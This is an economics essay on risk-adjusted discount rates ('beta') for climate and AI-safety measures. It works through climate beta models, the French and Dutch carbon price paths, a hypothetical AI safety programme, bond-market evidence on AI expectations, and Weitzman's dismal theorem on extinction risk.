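*The Climate Beta* traces the dispute to 2003, when Richard Howarth suggested a negative beta without analysing it in detail. In 2007 Sandsmark and Vennemo built the first explicit model. Its only uncertain quantity was the share of GDP that a given amount of warming destroys. If that share turns out to be large, people are poorer and each tonne of avoided emissions is worth more, so cutting emissions works as a hedge.

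Martin Weitzman extended the idea to catastrophic climate change in 2013. The argument is stronger if most of the risk premium compensates for a few terrible years, as in Robert Barro's account of rare disasters. A policy that makes such years less likely or less severe then has a large insurance value.

William Nordhaus reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. In his simulations, people were "on average richer" in the futures with the most warming. Fast growth had caused the extra emissions.

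Unlike Nordhaus, who let growth vary, Sandsmark and Vennemo assumed that growth before climate damage was certain, so it could not raise their beta.

### An example with four futures

Suppose that income per head in some future year, before climate damage, will be either 200 or 400. Emissions rise in proportion to income, and so does the share of income that warming destroys. That share is 2 percent at an income of 200 and 4 percent at 400 if damage is mild, and three times as high if damage is severe. The table shows consumption after damage and the benefit in that year of having avoided a tonne of emissions, which is proportional to both income and severity. The last column is for a more extreme case.

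| | Mild damage | Severe damage (3 times mild) | Catastrophic damage (10 times mild) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth: consumption | 196 | 188 | 160 |
| Slow growth: benefit | €10 | €30 | €100 |
| Fast growth: consumption | 384 | 352 | 240 |
| Fast growth: benefit | €20 | €60 | €200 |

More severe damage lowers beta because it reduces consumption while raising the benefit. Faster growth raises beta because it increases both. If growth is either slow or fast, damage is either mild or severe, and all four combinations are equally likely, beta is 0.9, the slope of the best-fit line for log benefit against log consumption. Growth matters more here because it almost doubles consumption, while severity changes consumption by less than a tenth. With γ = 2, the avoided tonne is worth 17 percent less than a safe benefit of the same expected size.

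If catastrophic damage replaces severe damage, beta falls to about −1 and the tonne is worth 6 percent more than the safe benefit. Beta is zero when the worse case is about seven times as harmful as the mild one. Warming would then destroy 14 percent of income in the slow-growth future and 28 percent in the fast-growth one.

### How the source of uncertainty sets the sign

Dietz, Gollier and Kessler derive this result from a simple model. Warming is proportional to total emissions, and emissions are proportional to income Y. The share of income lost, D, rises with warming to the power k, so that

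D = h · Y^k

where h stands for severity, which includes both how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how much harm warming does. Most economists think k is above 1, meaning that each further degree does more harm than the last. Consumption is proportional to Y(1 − D), and the benefit of avoiding a tonne is proportional to h · Y^k.

If only growth is uncertain, a 1 percent rise in Y raises the benefit by k percent and consumption by somewhat less than 1 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

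β = k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

If only severity is uncertain, a 1 percent rise in h raises the benefit by 1 percent and lowers consumption by D/(1 − D) percent, so

β = −(1 − D) / D

With k = 2 and damage of 5 percent of income, beta is 2.2 in the growth case and −19 in the severity case. The −19 looks extreme because severity has little effect on consumption. If damage is 10 percent worse than expected, the benefit rises by 10 percent but consumption falls by about half a percent.

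When both growth and climate severity are uncertain, beta is roughly the average of their two values, weighted by how much each contributes to the variance of log consumption. With values of 2.2 for growth and −19 for severity, beta reaches zero when severity accounts for only about a tenth of that variance, so it can be negative even when growth causes most of the uncertainty about consumption. The same calculation matters for AI, where faster progress could increase both wealth and danger.

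The growth formula assumes that damage is proportional to income, so a country twice as rich loses twice as much from the same warming. If the same warming instead costs a fixed amount of money regardless of income, beta in the growth case falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The remaining 1.1 comes from the extra emissions, which make each further tonne more harmful.

### Estimates by horizon

To estimate beta numerically, Dietz and colleagues used a modified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. They ran it 50,000 times with different values for ten uncertain inputs, including productivity growth, population, the cost of clean technology, the warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric CO₂ (climate sensitivity) and the harm done by warming. In each run, they removed one billion tonnes of CO₂ emissions in 2015 and recorded the gain in consumption per head in later years.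 The table shows the resulting betas for the model's business-as-usual emissions path.

| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus uncertainty about damage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All ten inputs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

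Temporary but persistent shocks to productivity account for most of the positive beta. Climate sensitivity is the only other input that changes the result much by itself, and its effect grows as CO₂ accumulates. If the world instead cuts emissions in line with a 2°C target, beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout, because an unexpectedly sensitive climate adds less warming when there is less CO₂.

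Under the current French formula, the 2065 beta of 0.97 gives a discount rate of 3.1 percent, almost the same as the default rate.

The simulations allowed for very bad outcomes. The distribution of climate sensitivity had a long upper tail, and the worst damage assumptions came close to those Weitzman had proposed. The positive beta is therefore not just a result of leaving catastrophes out. However, the model limits their influence because severe damage reduces investment and so later income, which lowers emissions and makes each avoided tonne less valuable.

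The assumption that damage grows in proportion to income has weaker support. On average the simulations assumed exact proportionality, based on a single earlier study that relied on a climate-economy model. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that development could be poor countries' best defence against climate change. If he is right, damage grows more slowly than income and beta is lower.

The size of the premium that goes with this beta is also uncertain. Consumption in the simulations has a variance of about 0.1 percent a year, which gives a premium of only 0.2 percentage points at γ = 2, while data from American financial markets suggest about 5 points. Dietz and colleagues lean towards the market figure, but accept that modelling the extreme risks that might explain it would require a new concept of beta. As with the transport betas, an estimate based mainly on ordinary growth shocks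 may not hold in a disaster.

### Later work

Some later models build the link between damage and growth into each simulation instead of estimating a beta. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), every simulation has its own path of discount rates, which rise and fall with consumption growth. Damage in a poor future therefore gets a lower discount rate. Stress discounting does the same with two scenarios. The approach avoids assuming a constant beta, but the result still depends on how widely growth and damage vary across the simulations.

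*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) shows in simulations that the social cost of carbon (the total damage from one more tonne of CO₂) rises strongly with climate sensitivity. The near-term discount rate also differs between simulations, because warming and spending on emission cuts affect consumption. These results support the mechanism behind a negative beta, but do not show that it outweighs the effect of growth.

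*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026) looks for policies that perform acceptably across competing models of the climate and economy. It favours a stringent, precautionary path under the discount rates it tests. Its reasoning depends on how much is lost by choosing the wrong policy, so it can support rapid emissions cuts whether the climate beta is positive or negative. However, it suggests that a high enough discount rate might weaken the case by reducing the weight given to the most extreme damage.

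In the 2021 survey by Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, economists who supported risk adjustment gave climate measures almost the same average discount rate as a risk-free benefit. This implies a beta of about zero, so economists in general do not seem to have adopted a beta near 1.

### A positive beta does not always lower the value

Because a higher beta also makes expected benefits grow faster, Dietz and colleagues conclude that the value of cutting emissions increases with beta. They use average American growth of about 2 percent and volatility of about 4 percent. With these figures, a higher beta raises present value whenever beta is above −10.5 if γ = 2, or above −2.5 if γ = 10. All their DICE estimates of beta are well above both thresholds.

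The conclusion that a higher beta raises the value of cutting emissions depends on a small risk premium. With γ = 2, the premium is only 0.3 percent, so raising beta from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 percentage points to the discount rate but about 2.1 points to the yearly growth of expected benefits. This doubles the present value of a benefit 40 years away. With the market premium of 5 percent, the same change in beta would reduce the present value by more than two thirds. Even γ = 10 gives a premium of only 1.6 percent. Dietz and colleagues therefore can't combine their conclusion with the market premium they favour.

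The French formulas fall between these cases. A benefit in 40 years that would be worth €100 at today's income has a present value of €62 with a beta of 0 and €54 with a beta of 1. The higher discount rate slightly outweighs the faster growth of benefits.

### Why carbon prices rise at the discount rate

In practice, both countries set their carbon price by working out what is needed to meet an emissions target at the lowest cost, not by estimating climate damage. *Hoe bepaal je de waarde van CO₂-uitstoot* (van Kempen and Bollen, 2025), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that this avoids much of the uncertainty about damage. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon range from tens to hundreds of euros per tonne.

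The price then follows a rule that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931 for non-renewable resources such as oil. A fixed carbon budget is similar, because each tonne emitted today leaves less for later. A country can save money by postponing cuts if the price of cutting a tonne rises more slowly than the discount rate, and by cutting earlier if it rises faster. Total cost is therefore lowest when the price rises at the discount rate.

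France's 2025 carbon values follow this rule until 2060. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan published them in its scientific council's opinion. The table compares them with the previous values, set out in *Les modalités d'usage de la valeur de l'action pour le climat* (Baumstark, Betry and Crémel, 2020). The two sets use the prices of different years.

| Euros per tonne of CO₂ | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 and later |
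|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 values (2018 prices) | – | 250 | 775 | 1,203 |
| 2025 values (2023 prices) | 256 | 300 | 563 | 771 |

The commission that proposed the new values raised the value for 2025 from €187 to €256, in 2023 prices, to match the stricter 2030 target in France's draft low-carbon strategy. The earlier path rose from 2040 at 4.5 percent a year, the standard discount rate when it was set, while the new one rises at 3.2 percent from the start.

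At a discount rate of 3.2 percent, €300 in 2030 and €771 in 2060 are both worth €256 in 2025. Avoiding a tonne therefore has the same present value in any year up to 2060. After that the carbon value stays constant, so its present value falls, to about €73 for a tonne avoided in 2100.

The 3.2 percent is also the French discount rate for a beta of 1. The council's opinion does not mention beta, so the agreement with the estimates from DICE may be a coincidence. The relevant beta also differs from the one estimated with DICE. Under a fixed target, avoiding a tonne saves the cost of another cut elsewhere, so beta depends on how that cost moves with the economy. Fast growth tends to raise the cost, since a larger economy has more emissions to cut. Disappointing clean technology also raises it but makes people poorer, so the sign of beta again depends on the source of uncertainty.

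Baumstark and colleagues told analysts to use project betas for CO₂-related risk, but any beta other than 1 now conflicts with the official price path. With a beta of 0 and a discount rate of 1.2 percent, a tonne avoided in 2060 would have a present value of €508, twice that of a tonne avoided in 2025. An appraisal would then favour delay even though the carbon budget is the same. To use a different beta consistently, the government would have to recalculate the whole price path.

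### The Dutch price paths

CPB and PBL's *Valuation of CO2 emissions in CBA* (2016) sets out the Dutch method. PBL is the government's environmental assessment agency. The two agencies took the carbon price in 2050 from each of their long-term scenarios and discounted it back to earlier years.

| Euros per tonne of CO₂ | 2015 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scenario | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| High scenario | 48 | 80 | 160 |
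| Warming limited to 2°C | 60–300 | 100–500 | 200–1,000 |

The High price is four times the Low price because the bureaus assume that countries will agree on stricter climate policy in a more prosperous world. Avoiding a tonne of emissions is therefore worth more in the richer future, which adds a political reason for a positive beta. But the size of the difference depends on that assumption, so it is not independent evidence about the climate beta.

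The bureaus used a rate of 3.5 percent, an average for Europe, although the standard Dutch discount rate was 3 percent. They acknowledged that, with the carbon price rising faster than the discount rate, a measure that cut emissions forever would have an infinite present value. They considered this harmless because real measures last only a limited time.

The Werkgroep discontovoet now ties the price path directly to the standard Dutch rate. Raising that rate from 2.25 to 2.8 percent makes the path steeper, with a lower price in the near future and a higher one in 2060. Over 35 years, a price that rises 2.25 percent a year grows by a factor of 2.2, and one that rises 2.8 percent a year grows by a factor of 2.6. The group chose to lower the discount rate only after 35 years partly so that the rate would stay constant until 2060, when the scenarios end.

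Because the Dutch risk-free rate is zero, the whole yearly rise in the carbon price comes from the risk premium. With a beta of 0, the price would be the same every year, and with a negative beta it would fall over time. For a given carbon budget, a lower beta means a higher price now and a lower one later, so the country would make more of its emissions cuts early.

Total emission cuts would not change, because the target fixes them. Van Kempen and Bollen recommend using damage estimates to choose the target and the target-based price to compare ways of meeting it. The climate beta therefore affects how much a country cuts emissions only if the government uses damage estimates to set its target.

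## An AI safety programme under the French and Dutch rules

Artificial intelligence could make a country much richer, but it could also cause a disaster there. As with climate policy, the beta of an AI safety measure therefore depends on whether its benefits arrive mainly in a richer future or a poorer one. A hypothetical public programme shows how much this matters.

The programme costs €250 million today and has two parts. The prevention part tests AI systems before companies release them. The damage-reduction part trains teams to contain AI incidents and restore services. The disaster has a 2 percent probability of striking in year 25. It would destroy 40 percent of that year's consumption, but humanity would survive.

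The country consumes €1,000 billion a year, so at today's income the disaster would cost €400 billion. Testing lowers the disaster's probability by 0.05 percentage points, which avoids an expected loss of €200 million. The response teams would save €10 billion if the disaster happened, an expected saving of another €200 million. Ignoring the small overlap between the two parts, the total expected benefit is €400 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

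### Would the appraisal rules apply?

At €250 million, the programme exceeds both French thresholds, €20 million for an appraisal and €100 million for an independent review. But these requirements cover only civil investment by central government bodies and public hospitals. According to the French government's budget annex, investment includes intangible assets such as research and development results. A test laboratory, its computers and its research would therefore probably count if a civilian agency paid for them.

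The salaries of response teams look more like running costs than investment. A law that makes companies test their own systems is not public investment, and military projects are exempt. If less than €100 million of the programme counted as investment, the programme would not need the independent review. The finance ministry's inspectors found the definition of a project ambiguous, and the government planned a draft circular for spring 2026 to clarify it. The inspectors also estimated that the procedures cover no more than a tenth of French public investment.

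The Dutch rules are broader in one respect. The Werkgroep discontovoet uses "project" for anything from a single investment to a sweeping change of policy, and it lists safety among the effects to value. The finance minister adopted all the group's recommendations in a letter to parliament, *Waardering van risico’s bij publieke investeringsprojecten* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). Cost-benefit analyses must use the new rates from 1 January 2026. The letter governs how analysts carry out these analyses, but does not itself require one for an AI programme.

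### Results at the official rates

Neither country has a known official beta for AI safety measures, so an analyst in France would use the default of 1. According to May 2023 minutes from France Stratégie, the French expert committee's working group on sector betas planned to extend its statistical work from transport to energy, climate and other sectors. The minutes also record the concern that past data may not reveal future betas. There are no past data for an AI disaster on this scale.

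In the Netherlands, the benefits would get the standard rate of 2.8 percent. The only lower Dutch rate is for unavoidable costs, so benefits that arrive in a disaster do not qualify for it.

The next table gives the present value of the programme's benefits. In the first column of values, €400 million is the forecast benefit for year 25. In the second, it is the benefit at today's income, and the analyst adds growth. The French rows use the official growth formula. The Dutch row assumes that damage grows by 1.15 percent a year, the French figure for income growth.

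| Rule | Discount rate | €400 million is the forecast for year 25 | €400 million is the benefit at today's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, beta of 1 | 3.2% | €182 million | €271 million |
| France, beta of 0 | 1.2% | €297 million | €297 million |
| France, beta of −1 | −0.8% | €489 million | €410 million |
| Netherlands, standard rate | 2.8% | €201 million | €267 million |

With a fixed forecast, the programme covers its cost of €250 million only at a beta of 0 or −1. When the forecast includes growth, the programme covers its cost in every row. Debating beta could therefore distract from the more basic question of whether the forecast already accounts for a richer country having more to lose.

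The effect of testing matters just as much. If testing lowered the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.05, the fixed forecast would rise to €600 million. The benefits would then be worth €273 million at the French default and €301 million at the Dutch rate, enough to cover the cost in both countries.

### What a euro is worth in the disaster

Since the example specifies the disaster, an analyst can value the benefits directly and do without a beta. At γ = 2, utility is proportional to −1/c, where c is consumption. Let today's consumption be 1, so that an extra euro today has a value of 1. Raising consumption in year 25 from a to b adds this much utility:

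1/a − 1/b = (b − a) / (ab)

Dividing by the gain in consumption, b − a, gives the average value of each euro gained:

value per euro = 1 / (ab)

This leaves out impatience. Including it at the French committee's rate of 0.435 percent a year would lower every value for year 25 by about 10 percent.

If consumption has not grown by year 25, the disaster cuts it from 1 to 0.6. The response teams raise it only slightly, so a and b are both close to 0.6, and each euro the teams save counts about 2.8 times (1/0.36). Prevention keeps consumption at 1 instead of 0.6, so each euro of loss it averts counts about 1.7 times (1/0.6). If the disaster destroys 90 percent of consumption, each euro counts 100 times (1/0.01) for the response teams and 10 times (1/0.1) for prevention.

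The two factors differ because prevention averts the whole loss, including the part that hurts least. At the disaster level of consumption, the first euro restored is worth 2.8. The last, when consumption is almost back to normal, is worth only 1, and the average is 1.7. The factor for damage reduction falls towards 1.7 as the measure becomes more effective. Response teams that halved the loss would raise consumption from 0.6 to 0.8, and each euro restored would be worth about 2.1 on average.

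Prevention's lower factor does not make it a worse use of money. Preventing the disaster would avert a €400 billion loss, worth €667 billion after weighting, while the response teams would save €10 billion, worth about €28 billion. The two parts have the same expected saving in the example only because testing rarely changes whether the disaster happens. After weighting, the response teams' expected benefits are worth €556 million and testing's €333 million, a total of €889 million.

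These results are sensitive to γ, especially for the worst disasters. The table includes results for γ = 1, at which doubling consumption halves the value of an extra euro, and for the French committee's value of 2.478.

| Gamma | Damage reduction, 40% fall | Prevention, 40% fall | Damage reduction, 90% fall | Prevention, 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 100 | 10 |
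| 2.478 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 301 | 22 |

For a 40 percent fall, choosing between these values changes the factors by about a half or a factor of two. For a 90 percent fall, the damage-reduction factor varies thirtyfold, so the appraisal of a near-total collapse depends mostly on the risk aversion assumed.

The calculation also assumes that the country bears the loss in a single year. Borrowing abroad would lower these factors, as it would after a national flood, but a worldwide AI disaster would leave few countries able to lend.

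### Why no single beta fits

Lucas's objection that no constant rate can accurately value insurance against disasters applies here. To reproduce a factor of 1.7, an analyst would have to lower the discount rate by about 2 percentage points (ln(1.67)/25) for a disaster in 25 years, and by about 5 points for one in 10 years.

The next table converts both factors into equivalent French betas, starting from the default rate of 3.2 percent and leaving the damage forecast unchanged.

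| Years until the disaster | Prevention: cut in the rate | Prevention: equivalent beta | Damage reduction: cut in the rate | Damage reduction: equivalent beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 points | −1.6 | 10.2 points | −4.1 |
| 25 | 2.0 points | 0.0 | 4.1 points | −1.0 |
| 40 | 1.3 points | 0.4 | 2.6 points | −0.3 |

The same disaster gives betas from −4.1 to 0.4, depending on when it happens and whether the measure prevents it or reduces the damage. For a disaster in 25 years, a beta of 0 suits prevention and a beta of about −1 suits damage reduction. An official beta for "AI safety" based on those figures would have to differ between prevention and damage reduction, even within the same programme, and would be wrong for a disaster in 10 years.

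If a disaster could happen in any year, the benefits would be spread over many dates, each with its own equivalent beta. A single beta might happen to match the total, but it would stop matching if the risk moved earlier or later.

### A disaster after a boom

The calculation so far assumes that, without a disaster, people in year 25 would be as rich as people today. Suppose instead that AI first triples consumption, which takes growth of about 4.5 percent a year. The disaster then cuts consumption from 3 to 1.8, leaving survivors 80 percent richer than people today. A euro of damage reduction counts 1/(1.8 × 1.8), or 0.31, and a euro of loss averted by prevention counts 1/(3 × 1.8), or 0.19.

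These factors are equivalent to discount rates of about 4.8 and 7.0 percent a year, well above the standard rates in both countries. After consumption has tripled, a disaster would have to destroy two thirds of it before damage reduction counted as much per euro as spending today, and 89 percent before prevention did.

However, a richer country also has more to lose. If the disaster still destroys 40 percent, the loss in euros triples, and so does the benefit of preventing it. The next table assumes that the response teams' savings grow in proportion too. The growth rate of 2.07 percent is the historical trend in world GDP used by *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares several forecasts of AI's effect on growth. The 7 percent comes from a model by Wachter and Wachter, described below with the market evidence. Both rates are for the whole economy,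 but the table applies them to consumption per head.

| Yearly growth before the disaster | Consumption before and after (today = 100) | Damage-reduction factor | Prevention factor | Expected benefit in year 25 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100, then 60 | 2.78 | 1.67 | €400 million | €889 million |
| 1.15% | 133, then 80 | 1.57 | 0.94 | €532 million | €668 million |
| 2.07% | 167, then 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | €668 million | €533 million |
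| 4.5% | 300, then 180 | 0.31 | 0.19 | €1,200 million | €296 million |
| 7% | 543, then 326 | 0.09 | 0.06 | €2,171 million | €164 million |

Economic growth can remove the extra value of a euro in the disaster even without an AI boom. At 2.07 percent growth, a loss of 40 percent only returns people to today's standard of living, so a euro of damage reduction counts the same as a euro today.

When consumption triples, the programme is still worth its €250 million cost, but only narrowly. If the response teams could save no more than €10 billion however rich the country became, the present value would fall to €173 million, less than the programme costs. An appraisal therefore needs as much evidence for the growth of the benefit as for the discount rate.

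### Is the programme a hedge?

Survivors can be richer than people today and still be poorer than they would otherwise have been. Beta depends on the second comparison, between possible futures in the same year. To find its sign, an analyst can compare the value of a euro from the programme in year 25 with that of a guaranteed euro in the same year. If the programme's euro is worth more, beta is negative and the programme is a hedge.

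Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI triples consumption. Otherwise, consumption grows by 1.15 percent a year to 1.33 times today's level. The disaster can happen only after a boom, and its overall probability is still 2 percent. A guaranteed euro in year 25 is then worth

0.50 × 0.565 + 0.48 × 0.111 + 0.02 × 0.309 = 0.34

The three terms cover a future without a boom, a boom without a disaster and a boom that ends in disaster. A euro of damage reduction is worth 0.31 euros and a euro of loss averted is worth 0.19. Both are below 0.34, so neither half of the programme is a hedge. The programme's benefits arrive only in futures where AI has already made people richer. Nordhaus found much the same for cuts in emissions.

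If the chance of a boom is 90 percent, a guaranteed euro is worth only 0.16, and both damage reduction and prevention become hedges. Damage reduction becomes a hedge when the chance of a boom exceeds about 57 percent, and prevention when it exceeds about 85 percent. So someone who considers an AI boom almost certain has a better case for a negative beta than someone who puts the chance at 50 percent, even if both expect the same disaster.

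### Which AI disasters follow a boom

An AI disaster could happen without an economic boom if a capable system and a few people are enough to cause it. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, or criminals might use it to disable power grids. Such attacks could happen before most companies have changed how they work, and so could a serious accident during the testing of a new system. The cases in the table with little or no growth fit these disasters best.

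Other disasters could happen only after AI had spread through the economy. If AI systems ran most freight, payments and electricity supply, a shared fault could stop all of them at once. The loss would be large because the economy depended on these systems, and it would probably depend on them because they had raised output. The same applies if people lost control of systems that already did most of the work. The cases with faster growth are more suitable for these disasters.

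Forecasts of the boom range widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* contrasts an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, equivalent to 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, with a forecast by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the years to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, so a disaster around that date would not follow a significant boom.

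When a disaster happens can matter more than how it is classified. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until a sudden catastrophe that nobody would survive. Such growth would raise consumption by 28 percent in five years and more than triple it in 25. A sudden disaster that people could survive might therefore also follow a boom.

A boom in national income may also leave most people worse off. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. At γ = 2, an extra euro is then worth 1.78 times as much to the household as before. An analyst who used average consumption would put the figure at 0.44 and would treat help for these households as a benefit that arrives in good times.

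The French formula has this weakness because it measures beta against GDP per head. To appraise a programme that protects displaced workers, the analyst would need to estimate those workers' consumption. In a more extreme case, Chen assumes that total consumption rises tenfold while the typical household's is halved. A 30 percent tax on the consumption of AI owners, paid out to households, would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the money went on administration and waste. Preparing such transfers would be a form of damage reduction, and a boom would make the transfers easier to pay for.

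### What bond markets suggest about AI

Interest rates might show whether investors expect a boom, a disaster or neither. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, because either expectation gives them less reason to save. The data come from inflation-linked bonds and surveys in different countries. In the 2026 version of the paper, real rates over medium horizons rise with both expected and actual growth.

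In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", which makes its effect on rates harder to predict.

The prospect of a survivable disaster lowers interest rates instead, because a safe bond would still pay out when people were poor. In the example without a boom, a 2 percent chance of losing 40 percent of consumption would lower the 25-year rate by about 0.14 percentage points. But a 10 percent chance that AI triples consumption would raise the same rate by 0.33 points. A modest chance of a boom could therefore hide the effect of investors' concern about a disaster on interest rates.

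*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in rates instead of their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If AI news had raised expected growth and changed nothing else, yields should have risen.

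To check whether this was chance, they compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. They also shifted the bond data in time while keeping the release dates fixed. With 15 trading days on either side of each release, and after correcting for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was 3.9 percent in the first test and 8.0 percent in the second. With 30 days, the probabilities were 13.2 and 15.0 percent, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

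Andrews and Farboodi also used a public forecast of when general AI would arrive, from the prediction site Metaculus. The forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved closer, and this result is not due to any one, two or three releases. However, yields did not rise around the releases where the date moved further away, although a simple link between AI progress and yields would suggest that they should.

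In the simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Greater fear of a survivable disaster could also explain falling yields, but Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty about consumption contributed little. The bond data therefore do not clearly support giving AI safety measures a negative beta.

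Other economists explain the fall without assuming lower growth or a disaster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca in which people differ in what they own. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares grows from 6 to over 20 percent. A boom that benefits AI owners can hurt the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds. Low bond yields are then compatible with a large boom, which Chow and colleagues' test would miss.

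Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that if investors expect AI to improve the government's finances, American government bonds become safer and their yields fall. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download. That difference would be hard to explain by the pace of AI progress alone.

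### What shares and investment add

In Chen's model of share prices, ordinary investors cannot buy founders' stakes or companies that do not exist yet, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance against losing income to AI. With a 1 percent yearly chance of the sudden advance described above, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. With a 0.5 percent chance, the ratios are 15.5 and 11.1.

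This would be evidence of a hedge, but one that protects the investor, and against displacement rather than a fall in national income. Chen chose the inputs rather than estimating them from share prices, and high prices for AI shares could equally reflect expected profits. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that one of its results, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as stated.

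*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from what companies spend on AI. If the companies are investing sensibly, their spending implies long-term growth of about 7 percent a year on average, with substantial risk. The risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the premium on shares rises by about 3 points. The method avoids the puzzle in bond yields, but it assumes that the companies' expectations are sound. It also does not show how much of the risk comes from a disaster and how much from a boom that fails to arrive.

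These market effects would enter the two official systems differently. The French committee fixed growth at 1.15 percent in its formula, so it would have to revise the formula before they could affect an appraisal. If the revision treated consumption as certain to triple in 25 years and kept gamma at 2.478, every rate would rise by about 8 percentage points, including the one for hedges.

Dutch rates follow markets more closely. The government will review them if the real risk-free rate, averaged over a year, moves by more than 1.5 percentage points within four years. A separate review could follow in 2027, when another official committee updates its figures for the returns that investors require. If a higher premium on shares then raised the standard rate from 2.8 to 3.8 percent, the present value of the programme's fixed €400 million benefit would fall from €201 million to €157 million.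 Part of that higher premium might reflect fear of the disaster that the programme is meant to prevent.

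## Human extinction: where the beta adjustment stops working

The value of an extra euro in a disaster rises without limit as the survivors get poorer. If nobody survives, consumption is zero and the discounting formula breaks down. To appraise measures against extinction, an analyst has to put a value on survival itself, which gives a positive beta of around 2.

### Dividing by zero

The next table shows what happens as consumption approaches zero. Losses are in years of today's consumption, with an extra euro today worth 1.

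| Consumption left | Extra euro, γ = 0.5 | Loss, γ = 0.5 | Extra euro, γ = 1 | Loss, γ = 1 | Extra euro, γ = 2 | Loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.4 | 10 | 2.3 | 100 | 9 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.8 | 100 | 4.6 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 1.9 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 0 | Infinite | 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The value of the last euro becomes infinite in every case. The total loss of welfare stays finite only if γ is below 1, so it is infinite at the French committee's value of 2.478.

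An infinite loss makes appraisal impossible. It remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth as much as one that eliminated it, and both would justify any cost. The risk-free rate would fail too, because the slightest chance of zero consumption would give a guaranteed future euro an infinite expected value.

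These infinities are also meaningless, because after extinction there is nobody to receive an extra euro. Response teams would have nobody to help, so prevention is the only useful measure.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that infinite values can arise even if consumption never quite reaches zero. The precaution term in the discounting formula, γ²σ²/2, treats the volatility σ as known, but Weitzman assumed that people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible values turns the normal distribution of log consumption into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same near the middle but makes extreme losses much more likely.

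Suppose the chance that log consumption falls by more than y is proportional to y^(−10). A fall of 5 leaves 0.7 percent of today's consumption, and a fall of 10 leaves 0.005 percent. The larger fall is about 1,000 times less likely, but at γ = 2 it makes an extra euro about 22,000 times as valuable. As falls get larger still, the value of an extra euro grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a guaranteed euro is infinite. More data lowers the estimated probability of extreme losses, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

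Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He applied it mainly to climate change, assuming a 5 percent probability that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1 percent probability that it would exceed 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude, and argued that such vagueness about extreme outcomes is a reason to take those outcomes more seriously.

One reply is to cut off the worst outcomes or put a floor under consumption. Weitzman also did this, choosing the floor to match the value people place on their own lives. If a life is worth λ times consumption and γ is 2, people die when consumption falls below

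D = 1 / (1 + λ)

of today's level. With λ at 100, Weitzman's rough figure for an individual, the floor is about 1 percent and an extra euro can count at most about 10,000 times. Weitzman thought the value of a whole civilisation might be much higher. At λ = 1,000, the maximum is about a million. The result is finite, but it depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well.

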